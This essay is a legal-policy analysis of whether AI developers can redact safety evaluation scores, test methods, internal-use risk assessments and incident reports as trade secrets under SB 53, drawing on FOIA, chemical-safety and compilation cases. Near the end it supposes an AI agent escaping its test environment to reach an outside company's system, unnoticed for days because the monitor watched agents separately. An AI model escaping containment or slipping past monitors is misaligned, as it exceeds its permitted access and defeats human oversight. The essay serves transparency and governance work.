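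Developers may also hide a score because criminals could use it to pick the most helpful model. Bowen and colleagues accept that security concerns may justify some secrecy, but would have companies give the details to government bodies instead. The risk of misuse, however, does not give the score economic value to a competitor. SB 53 lists public safety and cybersecurity as grounds for redaction separate from trade secrets, and a developer with this worry should rely on those.

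### Lenses and airbags

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in disputes about government records. One was *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The case concerned intraocular lenses, which surgeons implant in patients' eyes after removing cataracts. The lenses had been widely used for years when the Food and Drug Administration decided in 1977 that it needed better evidence of their safety. It let manufacturers keep selling them but required detailed reports of adverse reactions and other complications.

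In 1979 the Health Research Group, a nonprofit, requested much of this material under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency released some of it but withheld the rest as trade secrets, including several thousand adverse reaction reports, two summaries of complications and memorandums about the recall of one manufacturer's lenses. The agency relied on the definition in the 1939 Restatement, and the trial court agreed. The court reasoned that rivals would otherwise benefit for free from the manufacturers' costly research and testing.

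The D.C. Circuit rejected that definition. It held that, for records requests, a trade secret is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a company uses to make or process goods, and that results from innovation or substantial effort. The court called the connection between reports of eye complications and the making of lenses "tangential at best".

Congress had not defined "trade secret," so the court had to justify its choice of definition. It pointed out that the Restatement's definition would make the Act's separate category for confidential commercial information pointless. When the judges asked for an example of information that would fall only into that category under that definition, the government's lawyer couldn't give one. The judges also thought a definition developed for disputes with disloyal employees was a poor guide to what the public may see.

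The Health Research Group gained little from this, because the court held that most of the records were confidential commercial information. The manufacturers had submitted a long expert report and many depositions on the competitive injury they expected. The court sent seven documents back to the trial court to reconsider.

In a footnote, the court also explained that competitive injury means harm from competitors using the information, not harm from unhappy customers or from embarrassing publicity about, for example, violations of safety laws. This is the same distinction as between the recipe and the mice. In 2019, *Argus Leader* replaced the test that the footnote explained, and Varadarajan (2021) expects the new standard to greatly expand companies' ability to shield what they give the government. She sees the same trend in trade-secret lawsuits, where courts have moved from strict limits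 towards asking how a company treats its information and what it prefers.

The airbag case made explicit the distinction between how a product is made and how it performs. In 1997 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked nine manufacturers and importers for information about their airbags from 1990 to 1998. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, requested the answers. Of the 33 items still in dispute when the trial court ruled, it held that ten were trade secrets, including the patterns in which the airbags folded and tore, the number of inflation stages, and the tank tests that measured the inflators.

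The D.C. Circuit reversed that part of the ruling in *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2001). The ten items concerned "what features an airbag has and how it performs," not how a company makes one. The judges were persuaded that the information was valuable to competitors and hard to obtain, but their definition required more. Even a test of an inflator fell outside it. They left open whether the ten items were confidential commercial information and sent the case back. According to Public Citizen's *Center for Auto Safety v. NHTSA (I)*, the parties then settled, and the agency agreed to disclose several categories.

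Line (a) describes how a model performs. If a federal agency held it and somebody requested it, it would clearly not be a trade secret under these cases, although the agency could probably still withhold it as confidential. The Department of Justice's guide to the Act still cites the 1983 definition and contrasts it with the Restatement's.

The 1983 court's definition does not govern a developer that redacts a published report in California or sues a rival. The court limited it to the Freedom of Information Act and said that it meant to suggest nothing about the term elsewhere. Its reasoning also gives developers some help, because it quoted a law review article's objection that the Restatement's definition would turn "virtually all undisclosed health and safety testing data" into trade secrets. The modern statutory definitions cover at least as many kinds of information as the Restatement's.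 According to Skadden's *Protecting Trade Secrets Disclosed To The FDA* (2018), which cites a 2015 decision by a federal court in Florida, courts have also held outside that Act that clinical study reports can be protectable trade secrets.

AI evaluations differ from medical studies, however, in ways that weaken the comparison. A lens manufacturer needed evidence of safety to win marketing approval, so a rival with access to the results might avoid some expensive research. None of the AI laws described above requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Even if one did, OpenAI could hardly prove that its model was safe by submitting Anthropic's scores. Lenses of similar design may cause similar complications, but each AI model needs its own test. The clinical cases therefore support protecting results about a technique that several companies might use, such as the failed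 refusal training, more than they support protecting a score that describes a single model.

Only part of the reasoning for the narrower definition would apply if a California court were interpreting SB 53. Like the earlier dispute, SB 53 concerns what the public may see, not the conduct of disloyal employees. But the argument about the second category doesn't carry over, because SB 53's redaction clause has no general ground for confidential business information. The lens manufacturers lost the argument over trade secrets and still kept most of their reports private, whereas a developer that lost it under SB 53 would have to publish unless it could rely on one of the security grounds. That makes the narrower definition more attractive to people who want disclosure, but it may also make a judge more reluctant to adopt it.

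### Harder scores

If the model in line (a) is months away from release, no outsider can test it, and the score gives competitors an early sign of what they will face. This is probably a developer's strongest case for treating a bare result as a trade secret. But the score loses value when the model goes on sale or rivals reach similar scores. SB 53's summaries of internal use arrive about every three months, so line (a) might be a trade secret when the state receives it and worthless to competitors a year later. If the developer only ever uses the model internally, the score could stay valuable for longer, but only while it still reveals something about the developer's lead.

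A score may also hint at a secret it doesn't contain. Suppose two versions of a model are the same size and took the same computing power to train, but one completes the attack in 10 of 100 runs and the other in 40. A rival who saw both scores would suspect that the developer had found a better way to train, but would not know what it was. Hattingh, discussing xAI's constitutional claim, argues that a company can't establish that a law takes its secret merely because the disclosure gives clues about it. He adds that a developer could reveal that it filters its training data without giving away its filtering method. He is addressing a different legal question, but the same reasoning suggests that the training technique is the trade secret and the scores are not.

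The position changes if the developer's table gives a score after each labeled stage of training, because the table then discloses the technique. In the airbag case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that "substantial differences in level of detail can produce a difference in type of information", and Toyota's general figures for a generic vehicle did not show that it customarily released figures for every model and year. A developer that has published one overall score could similarly argue that it has not given up the confidentiality of the breakdown.

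Finally, an outside evaluator may already know the result. If the developer hired the evaluator under a non-disclosure agreement, this makes little difference, since controlled sharing doesn't end secrecy. The airbag judges took a similar view of a company's disclosures to selected recipients but not the general public. But evaluators also work without such agreements. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly tested the public versions of models, using the same kind of access that customers buy. An evaluator that measures line (a) this way has discovered it independently and owes the developer no duty of confidence beyond whatever the terms of service impose. Publishing the result would end its secrecy. Even if the evaluator stays silent and rivals technically still don't know the developer's score, the evaluator's success is good evidence that any competent competitor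 could have found it too.

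## Can the findings be separated from the methods behind them?

A rival that buys access to a model can sometimes reproduce the developer's score, but it can't see how the developer ran the test. That makes methods better candidates for trade-secret protection than results. Line (b) of the invented summary describes the method behind the 4 successes in 10 runs: a set of hacking tools, a prompt that testers refined over several weeks, and a fixed amount of computing time. A rival that obtained the tools and the prompt could use them on its own models straight away.

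### What a developer has to protect

Trade-secret definitions easily cover the methods behind the findings. Hattingh describes procedures, methods, techniques and processes as "precisely the sort of thing" that could qualify. Even the 1939 Restatement, which required continuous use, would have covered a test that a company runs on every model it builds. A good test, unlike a score, also keeps its value after the tested model goes on sale. However, some parts of a method are much easier to defend as trade secrets than others.

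Private task sets are collections of test problems that the developer has not published. Experts have to write and check them, so a rival that obtained a set could save that expense. The owner also needs secrecy because, if the answers leak into a model's training data, the model may score well only because it memorized them. As with the password in Haines's example, secrecy here protects the owner without keeping anything useful from a rival, so only the saved expense should count.

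Scoring tools, the software that decides whether a run succeeded, are also worth copying, especially for long tasks where success is hard to define.

The prompting set-up is probably the strongest candidate for a trade secret. It includes the prompt and the "scaffolding", the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that scaffolding can significantly affect performance even when the underlying model stays the same. A set-up that brings out a model's hacking skill in a test might therefore also improve a programming product the developer sells.

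Safeguard settings, such as the level of suspicion at which a filter blocks a request, are weaker candidates for trade secret protection. A rival with a different filter learns very little from another company's threshold. The design of the filter would be more useful to it.

Some of this material is already public. Anyone can download the tasks in an open benchmark, and OpenAI described the methods behind its weapons tests of o1. Outside evaluators see more than the public does. Under the scheme that Charnock and colleagues propose, even evaluators with the least access would receive the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and a description of the model's tools and permissions. A developer that runs a public benchmark can't claim the tasks as trade secrets. It might still claim its own prompts, or an unusual combination of public tests, because the statutes also protect compilations.

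Line (b) reveals almost none of this, because it mentions tools and a refined prompt without including them. So a developer can have a very strong trade secret claim to the prompt and a weak one to the sentence that mentions it.

### How chemical law draws the line

The Toxic Substances Control Act, which governs industrial chemicals in the United States, has separated safety findings from trade secrets since 1976. Companies must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) information about the chemicals they make, and Section 14 generally forbids the agency from disclosing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Section 14(b) lifts that ban for health and safety studies of any chemical that is on the market, or for which the Act requires testing or advance notice to the agency. The EPA can't refuse a Freedom of Information Act request for such a study on the ground that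 the study is commercially confidential.

The provision doesn't authorise the EPA to release information that discloses the processes used to make a chemical, or the proportions of the ingredients in a mixture. Confidential details also stay protected when they appear in the same document as a study, so officials have to sort the contents passage by passage.

In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit considered how much of the report a company submits counts as the study. The Environmental Defense Fund, a nonprofit, argued that all of it did. The EPA's rule left out some contents, including the company's name, marketing plans and financial data. The court sided with the agency, holding that a study is the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data on which the evaluation rests. It accepted the exclusions because the excluded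 items had nothing to do with "the methods used, the results reported, or the reasoning provided".

This means that the testing method can be disclosed, since section 14(b) protects the process for making the chemical, not the one for testing it. The federal pesticide statute, as quoted on the legal site OpenJurist, is even more explicit. It makes available to the public all information on the "objectives, methodology, results, or significance" of tests on registered pesticides, and protects manufacturing and quality control processes. Neither statute makes test results public while keeping the testing methods secret, as AI developers might prefer.

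Companies and the EPA have still disagreed about which information belongs to a study and which to a process. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 720.3 Definitions*, part of the EPA's rules on new chemicals, treats a chemical's identity as always part of a study of it. Manufacturers object that a competitor who knows the identity can work out how to make the substance. According to a blog post by the Environmental Defense Fund (2010), the EPA answered that disclosing a process's end product does not disclose the process, because the competitor would have to supply the process from its own expertise or research. An article from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond (2018) argues instead that Congress opened studies as a whole but meant to protect the trade secrets in or underlying them. The current text of section 14(b) seems closer to the EPA's position, since it protects formulas and molecular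 structures only if they disclose a process or a mixture's proportions.

The invented summary would come out like this if a similar law covered AI:

| Line | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (a) 4 successes in 10 runs | Open | It is the result of a test |
| (b) Tools, prompt and computing budget | Open | It describes how the developer ran the test |
| (c) Low risk, with reasons | Open | The EPA's definition of a study includes assessments of risk |
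| (d) Model leads a quarter of research tasks | Open in outline, protected in detail | It concerns how the developer makes its models, but section 14(b) doesn't protect general descriptions of a process |
| (e) Agent reached an outside system | Open | The EPA's definition covers any data that bear on a substance's effects, even outside a formal study |

The developer's trade secret claim would be strongest for the details of how it trains models. Charnock and colleagues list the proportions of different material in the training data among the things a developer might show a trusted evaluator, and these closely resemble the proportions of ingredients in a mixture.

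Line (b) fits less neatly, because AI developers can use a test to make the product. A laboratory that measures how many water fleas a chemical kills learns nothing about how to manufacture it. But if software can score a task automatically, a developer can also train a model by rewarding it for solving that task. The developer could then say that its tasks and scoring tools disclose a manufacturing process, and if regulators accepted this, the exception could cover most private tests. However, to protect a safety test on these grounds, the developer would have to admit that it had trained the model on the test, and so that the score is no longer strong evidence of what the model can do elsewhere.

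### What a score means without its method

Suppose two developers each report that its model completed a simulated attack in 4 of 10 runs. The first developer spent weeks refining the prompt, as in line (b), and the second typed a single sentence. The second model is probably more dangerous, since careful prompting would presumably raise its score. A reader who sees only the two results would rate the models the same.

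The number of attempts matters too. If a model succeeds 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, somebody who can try five times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6⁵). The number matters even more when a report finds no successes. After 0 successes in 10 runs, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 26%. After 0 in 100, it is about 3%. "The model never completed the attack" would be true in both cases, but it is reassuring only after 100 runs.

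To interpret a result, readers need to know how many test runs the developer made, whether the safeguards were on, and roughly how many hours the testers spent. No rival would pay for these details, so the developer has hardly any trade-secret argument for withholding them. The conflict is over the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the tools and prompts, which matter to both readers and competitors.

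Chemical regulators have asked whether readers need a piece of information to interpret a study, and that test would help here. In an older rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, the EPA asked companies that claimed a chemical's identity was not needed for this purpose to explain why, including how a less specific identity would suffice. In the EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023), the rule at issue in the 2024 case, the agency found laboratory technicians' names an easy case for exclusion, but it rejected some proposals to exclude more kinds of information because it could not say categorically that readers would never need them to interpret a study. The same test would separate the number of runs in an AI evaluation, which readers always need, from the testers' names, which they rarely need.

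Separating findings from methods would not settle every case. Hattingh imagines a new, highly efficient testing procedure that a competitor could easily reconstruct from its basic premise. Suppose, for example, that a developer discovers that a model's skill at finding mistakes in other people's plans predicts its success in a week-long simulation. Anyone who knows this can build the test, but if the developer publishes only that it used "a validated short test", readers can't judge whether the test is any good. Hattingh concludes that a developer could lawfully redact such a procedure entirely under a bill that protects trade secrets without exception. He suggests that a law could specifically require "descriptions of techniques used for safety testing necessary to assess their adequacy", even if some of them are trade secrets.

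Procedures this simple are probably rare. Most of the methods in line (b) took weeks, and a one-sentence description would not let anyone skip that work. But Hattingh also warns that a high-level description may sometimes be too vague to convey the risk, and that outsiders may need databases or the model's weights, which are very likely core trade secrets.

### What evaluators ask for

People who test models for a living want considerably more than line (b). Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports, existing standards and earlier research, consulted experts, and sorted the information a company could give an outside evaluator into three levels. Two of their categories bear directly on the invented summary:

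| Level | About the company's own evaluations | About its safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Statements about the tests, including conflicting results, dangerous tendencies and techniques for drawing out abilities | A list of safeguards, known vulnerabilities and types of incident tracked |
| Substantial | Description of the methods, sample sizes, confidence intervals and how much of the relevant range of tasks the test covers | Filter thresholds, performance figures and the design of filters and monitors |
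| Comprehensive | Full reports, transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave and analysis of how well safeguards work | Direct access to the filters and to the data used to train refusals |

At the minimal level, an evaluator may learn little about how a company got its results. For example, OpenAI once gave METR an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. With full reports and transcripts, an evaluator can tell whether a poor score reflects a real limit on the model's ability or inadequate testing, and whether the company reported only scores with safeguards on.

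Charnock and colleagues think the level of access that counts as "appropriate" under the EU Code depends on the circumstances. Minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability might call for the substantial level. These levels are proposals, and nobody has yet measured how much each one improves the accuracy of an evaluation.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly complain in *Frontier AI Auditing* that what companies publish rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation, or enough to tell whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They accept that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them, so they want independent auditors to see those details in confidence rather than have companies publish everything. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations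 that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in wider access. But their central observation is certainly true of line (a).

### Ways to disclose part of a method

A developer can often give readers most of what they need without revealing its whole method to rivals, most simply by using ranges. Section 14(b) lets the EPA publish combined manufacturing volumes for a chemical as a range when the exact figure would reveal confidential information. A developer could similarly say that its testers spent between 200 and 500 hours on the prompt. Ranges work well for effort, computing time and numbers of runs, but not for the text of the prompt itself.

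Chemical law uses generic descriptions for information that isn't numerical. A company that keeps a chemical's identity confidential must supply a substitute name that describes the structure "as specifically as practicable" while protecting the features whose disclosure would harm the company competitively. Line (b) could meet a comparable standard with a few more words, such as "eleven publicly available hacking tools and two of our own, on a network with standard commercial defences". Readers would learn much more about the task's difficulty without rivals gaining the two private tools.

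Delaying publication works better for scores than for methods. A score loses most of its value as a secret when the model goes on sale, so a developer could publish it then with little commercial harm. But the developer may want to reuse the prompt and tasks on its next model, and publishing them would spoil the test. It could release tasks when it retires them, which would at least let outsiders check old results. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, many confidentiality claims expire after ten years unless the company renews them. Ten years would be far too long for AI, because a test that old would have little practical use.

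The law can also restrict who receives a document. In its 2023 rule, the EPA mentions a provision of the pesticide statute that limits certain data to people who can certify that they are not acting for a business that makes or sells pesticides abroad. An AI law could in principle open test methods to academics and journalists but not to competing developers, although readers could still pass them on.

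Full disclosure to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement allows the most thorough check, because the auditor can examine the actual prompt. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that switch off automatically and logs of every file an evaluator opens. Under the chemical statute, a physician treating an exposed patient can similarly obtain confidential information from the EPA after explaining the need for it and agreeing to keep it confidential. In an emergency, the physician can complete the paperwork later.

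This has drawbacks. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluator working for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Outside evaluators also get little time. They had at most a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would not have been long enough to make much use of hundreds of pages of test records. And the public would have to trust the auditor's summary without being able to check it. That is still better than trusting the developer's, provided the auditor is independent and the developer can't edit the conclusions.

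### Keeping details from rivals and from attackers

Companies sometimes withhold a detail to keep it from criminals rather than competitors. These reasons call for different treatment, and a law on chemical plants shows how a government can act on the second alone.

Under the Clean Air Act, plants that handle dangerous substances must file risk management plans with the EPA, including estimates of what a worst-case release would do to the surrounding area. These scenarios are useful to people living nearby, but they might also help a terrorist choose a target. In 1999 Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which barred officials from releasing the scenarios under the Freedom of Information Act for a year, and indefinitely if the government issued rules on access within that year. It also required the President to assess how much posting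 the scenarios online would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents.

The resulting rule let people see the scenarios but made them difficult to collect in bulk. According to an EPA fact sheet of the same title (2000), anyone with photo identification could read the scenarios for up to ten plants a month at one of at least 50 federal reading rooms, taking notes but no copies. The internet version of the plans left out the details that would most help someone choose a target. Residents could also submit an address and learn whether it might lie within a danger zone, without seeing the scenario. The government's assessment had found that people respond far more to information that someone has already interpreted for them.

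None of this would protect a trade secret. A competitor could send an employee to the reading room, and the Act required the EPA to give the data to qualified researchers from industry, who were not allowed to pass it on. Congress didn't ask whether the scenarios had economic value. It also let each plant publish its own scenarios, and if a plant did so without restriction, officials no longer faced penalties for releasing them.

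The details behind line (b) divide roughly as follows:

| Detail | Useful to a rival? | Useful to an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of runs and hours of effort | Hardly | Hardly |
| Private tasks and scoring software | Yes | Only if the tasks contain hazardous information |
| Refined prompt and private hacking tools | Yes | Yes |
| Filter thresholds and known gaps in safeguards | Slightly | Yes |

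A developer has no good ground for withholding the number of runs. It can claim the scoring software as a trade secret but would struggle to argue that disclosing it would endanger the public. It should rely on SB 53's security grounds to withhold gaps in its safeguards. It can withhold the refined prompt on both trade secret and security grounds.

The trade secret and security grounds for redaction also expire at different times. If every leading developer learned of the same weakness in a common type of filter, none of them could claim it as a trade secret, but publishing it might still help criminals until the developers repaired their filters. After the repair, the security reason would largely disappear, while a novel design for the new filter could remain a trade secret for years. For this reason, Hattingh would let companies keep redacting on security grounds even when the public's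 need for information overrides a trade secret.

A security claim can also be too broad, and a company that doesn't want to explain a bad result may cite "public safety" instead. In the chemical case, the government assessed the danger and the benefits before setting the rule on access, and plant owners didn't decide what residents could see. Under SB 53, the developer makes the first decision about what to redact from its published documents.

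## Are risk assessments a trade secret as a whole?

A developer might claim its entire risk assessment as a trade secret to avoid deciding passage by passage what to black out. The claim is appealing because nearly every assessment contains something a rival would like to read. Line (c) of the invented summary rates the risk from internal use as low and gives reasons, and line (d) states that the model leads a quarter of the developer's research tasks. A full assessment would add many pages of the same mixture, including business facts and planned safeguards that the developer hasn't built.

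### Information and labels

Trade-secret law protects information, whatever document it appears in. Stamping every page "trade secret", like requiring a non-disclosure agreement, is evidence that a company tried to protect the information, but not that the information has value. Even line (c) contains a judgement (the risk is low), a fact about security (a monitor exists) and a working practice (staff review changes to the code), and each has to meet the definition separately. A plan to replace the monitor with a better design could qualify before anyone builds it, because the American definitions cover potential value, but including that plan in the same document would not help the risk rating qualify.

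Developers can separate confidential material from the rest of a risk assessment when they want to. Anthropic produced its August 2026 risk report in public and private versions, and METR had access to both for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). A judgement in the public version is not secret, even if it also appears in the private one.

### The contents of an internal-use assessment

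In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues sort what a developer might disclose into four categories. For each one they give the developer's likely worries and some remedies:

| Category | Commercial or security worry | Reputational worry | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including the share of computing power that internal models use | Rivals learn the research strategy or hear of a new model early, and may speed up | None given | Tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay; publish normalised figures |
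| Usage: tasks, autonomy and human review | Rivals see where models work in the training process, or learn of a new use | Light human oversight attracts scrutiny | Publish a general summary; give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safety mitigations | Attackers or misaligned models learn how to evade them | Stress tests show weak safeguards | Publish redacted or general accounts; share the rest through secure channels |
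| Governance: prohibited uses, access and reviews | Details of access and audits are sensitive | Missing processes come to light | Publish summaries; keep outside reviews confidential |

An exact figure for computing power is probably the best trade-secret candidate in the table, because outsiders can't measure it and a rival could use it to plan its own spending. But a developer can publish a ratio without revealing the amounts behind it. For example, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic has disclosed that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week of July 2026, and about 12% of the part that AI drove.

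Early news of a new model seems to help rivals less than one might expect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on about 11 weeks of work with internal data and staff interviews. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but the published report gives the months when three unreleased models finished training, the last of them in September and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic apparently didn't think those dates would help rivals much.

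Information about the tasks a developer gives its models is valuable to rivals only when it is detailed. Every leading developer uses models to write code, so a rival learns nothing from a report that one of them does. OpenAI has even disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its programming model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A description of which steps in preparing training data a model has taken over, and in what order, would be much closer to a recipe that a rival could follow.

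For findings about autonomy, disclosure mainly threatens the developer's reputation. Suppose the developer in line (c) admits that staff review only 5% of the changes its model makes to training code. Customers and regulators would be alarmed, but a rival could hardly use the number, except perhaps to justify reviewing less itself. Charnock and colleagues concede that general summaries can't remove the risk that regulators will find a practice concerning. Trade-secret law can't remove that risk either, at least on the narrower reading of the value condition.

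They distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch particular violations. Describing an alignment practice generally exposes no specific weakness, but describing a safeguard may. This distinction is useful for judging security risk but not commercial value, because a new alignment technique could be worth copying even though an attacker would learn nothing from it. The mere fact that a monitor exists is worth very little to anyone, and Anthropic has published far more than that. It has disclosed that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on its most-used internal platform and that every action passes through a monitor. In August the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 20,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month.

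Governance rules are the weakest candidates for trade secret protection. Anthropic disclosed that it tested Claude Mythos Preview's alignment for 24 hours before using the model widely inside the company, and a rival could adopt the same rule without gaining any advantage over Anthropic. A serious argument for some confidentiality is that a company that must publish whatever it finds may stop examining itself closely. But that argument would apply equally to a company with no competitors, and it supports giving the findings to a regulator or an outside reviewer in private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive passages from an evaluator's report, with the evaluator ensuring that they don't remove findings merely because they are unfavourable.

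### The share of research that AI does

Line (d) is harder because its number interests the public and competitors for much the same reason, namely that it indicates how fast the developer may be moving.

Anthropic published almost exactly this figure on September 17, 2026. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated its tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the "leads" level, the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI at least did large parts of it under close human direction. The raters drew on internal records, including messages on Slack, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

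A developer that wanted to hide its own figure could argue that rivals would change their plans if they saw it. A company deciding whether to move computing power from customers to its own research agents would want to know how soon the change brings results, and a rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is encouraging. Charnock and colleagues fear that disclosures about computing power might similarly push competitors to automate their research faster. A series of figures reveals more, because rivals can extrapolate from it. In November, thezvi's newsletter *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors) quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

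But a rival can't do much with the number. It covers everything from routine engineering to research, and rivals can't tell from it which tasks the model leads or how the company arranged the work. They also can't compare it reliably with their own figures. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Anthropic still plans to publish such measurements regularly, and says that other developers could do the same. It had already reported, in *When AI builds itself*, that its engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

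Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic was also calling for the industry to slow down and wrote that "the public needs more information". Anthropic therefore had a political reason to accept some commercial loss. But now that Anthropic has published its figure, the developer in line (d) could protect only the fact that it has caught up with Anthropic, and that would soon be out of date.

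Anthropic seems to distinguish the pace of its progress from the causes. It let METR publish its conclusion that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but withheld much of the evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup" would be commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap. He was defending his company's redactions, and the roadmap point is as much about safety as about money. Still, his distinction roughly matches the definition of a trade secret. A breakdown of line (d) by task, with an account of how the developer handed each task over, would be a strong trade secret. The quarter by itself is a weak one, and probably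 stops being one within months.

### What a rival learns from "low"

Readers of an assessment most want the overall rating in line (c), which is almost useless to a competitor. A weak model with poor safeguards and a powerful model with excellent ones could both be rated "low", so a competitor can't tell from the rating which kind of model the developer has. A competitor also can't use the rating for its own model, because the rating depends on the developer's model, staff and monitoring.

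Practice is consistent with this. METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, although Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's separate review agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low.

The reasons for a rating can be as useless to competitors as the rating itself, and much more useful to the public. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its model at the time, couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A rival might learn a little about the model's limits from this, but the public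 learns that the "very low" rating had thin support.

Precision matters less to competitors than developers may claim. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, though the company thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The difference between "less than 2" and "about 1.97" is of almost no use to a rival, but a reader who sees only "less than 2" might imagine 1.3.

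A developer might have an honest trade-secret argument for hiding that a model has crossed a risk threshold, but not for hiding that it hasn't. METR, for example, thought it plausible that the July models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If a developer's published policy defines the threshold, rivals who learn that a model has crossed it also learn that the developer has reached a particular level of capability, much as they would from a high test score. As with scores, the argument is strongest for the first company to reach that level.

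### Facts that are worth more together

A developer could accept all of this and still claim the assessment as a compilation. The Uniform Act, the federal statute and California's code all mention compilations, and a collection can be a trade secret even if every item in it is public, as long as the combination has value that rivals can't readily obtain by assembling it themselves.

In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court in Atlanta considered a database of life insurance premiums. Compulife, which kept the database, let anybody request individual quotes free on a website. A hacker working for competitors used a program to request quotes automatically and collected more than 43 million. The trial judge rejected the trade-secret claim over this collection because the quotes were public. The appeals court disagreed with that reasoning and sent the case back. It reasoned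 that nobody could have gathered so many quotes by hand, so the collection could still be secret, and taking enough individual quotes could amount to taking the secret.

Some risk assessments would pass this test. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages to Anthropic. The data METR had seen included the company's past gains in training efficiency, its computing power by area, its spending on AI agents over time, and which staff members had contributed to which advances. A rival with all of this data could see which investments had worked, even if it already knew some of the entries. The invented summary would fail the test because its five lines have no particular arrangement, and anyone who knew them separately could easily put them together.

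The doctrine also protects less than a developer would want when redacting. Compulife could object to someone copying its database, but not to a customer learning the price of one policy. A developer can likewise stop a rival from taking its 100-page assessment, but the finding that "the risk is low" doesn't become a secret by appearing in it. The developer might answer that a state which collects and publishes a few facts every quarter will eventually reassemble the whole, as the hacker did. But at five lines a quarter, the state would have only twenty lines of the 100 pages after a year.

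The compilation argument is stronger against people who see everything at once. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators working in a developer's offices will see sensitive material, sometimes by accident. They suggest supervising the evaluators, limiting what they can take off the premises, and writing cooling-off periods into their contracts.

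## Can the facts of an incident be a trade secret?

Line (e) of the invented summary records that an agent running on the developer's model reached an outside company's system on August 12. The other four lines describe things the developer did or measured itself, but the outside company may know as much about this incident as the developer does.

Line (e) states only what happened, to whom and when. Suppose the developer investigates, and its engineers add that the agent got out because every test environment fetched its software from one shared store, that nobody noticed for four days because the monitor watched each agent separately, and that a new monitor now compares agents across tests. These additions reveal the cause, part of the system's design and the fix. A developer has a poor trade-secret claim to the event, but sometimes has a good claim to these other details.

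### The bare event

A company that an AI agent has broken into can find the intrusion in its own records. It owes the developer no duty of confidence, so it can tell its customers, the police or a newspaper, and once it does, the event is no longer secret. Sometimes no outsider knows, either because the victim never notices or because the agent leaves its test environment but touches only the developer's own machines. The developer then has a secret, and its trade secret claim depends on whether that secret has economic value to others.

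The 1939 Restatement excluded single events from trade secret protection, which would have settled this question. Modern definitions dropped that exclusion, so a court has to ask what a rival could gain from knowing about the August 12 incident. A rival can't repeat it or use it to build anything. As with the bakery's mice, most of the harm from disclosure would come from customers who leave, a victim who sues and officials who ask questions, rather than from rivals.

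If the agent ran on an unreleased model, rivals may still learn something about that model from the event, much as they would from a high score in line (a). But one success under unplanned conditions is a poor measure of ability. A developer worried about this could report the event without naming the model, although readers would reasonably want to know whether customers can already use it.

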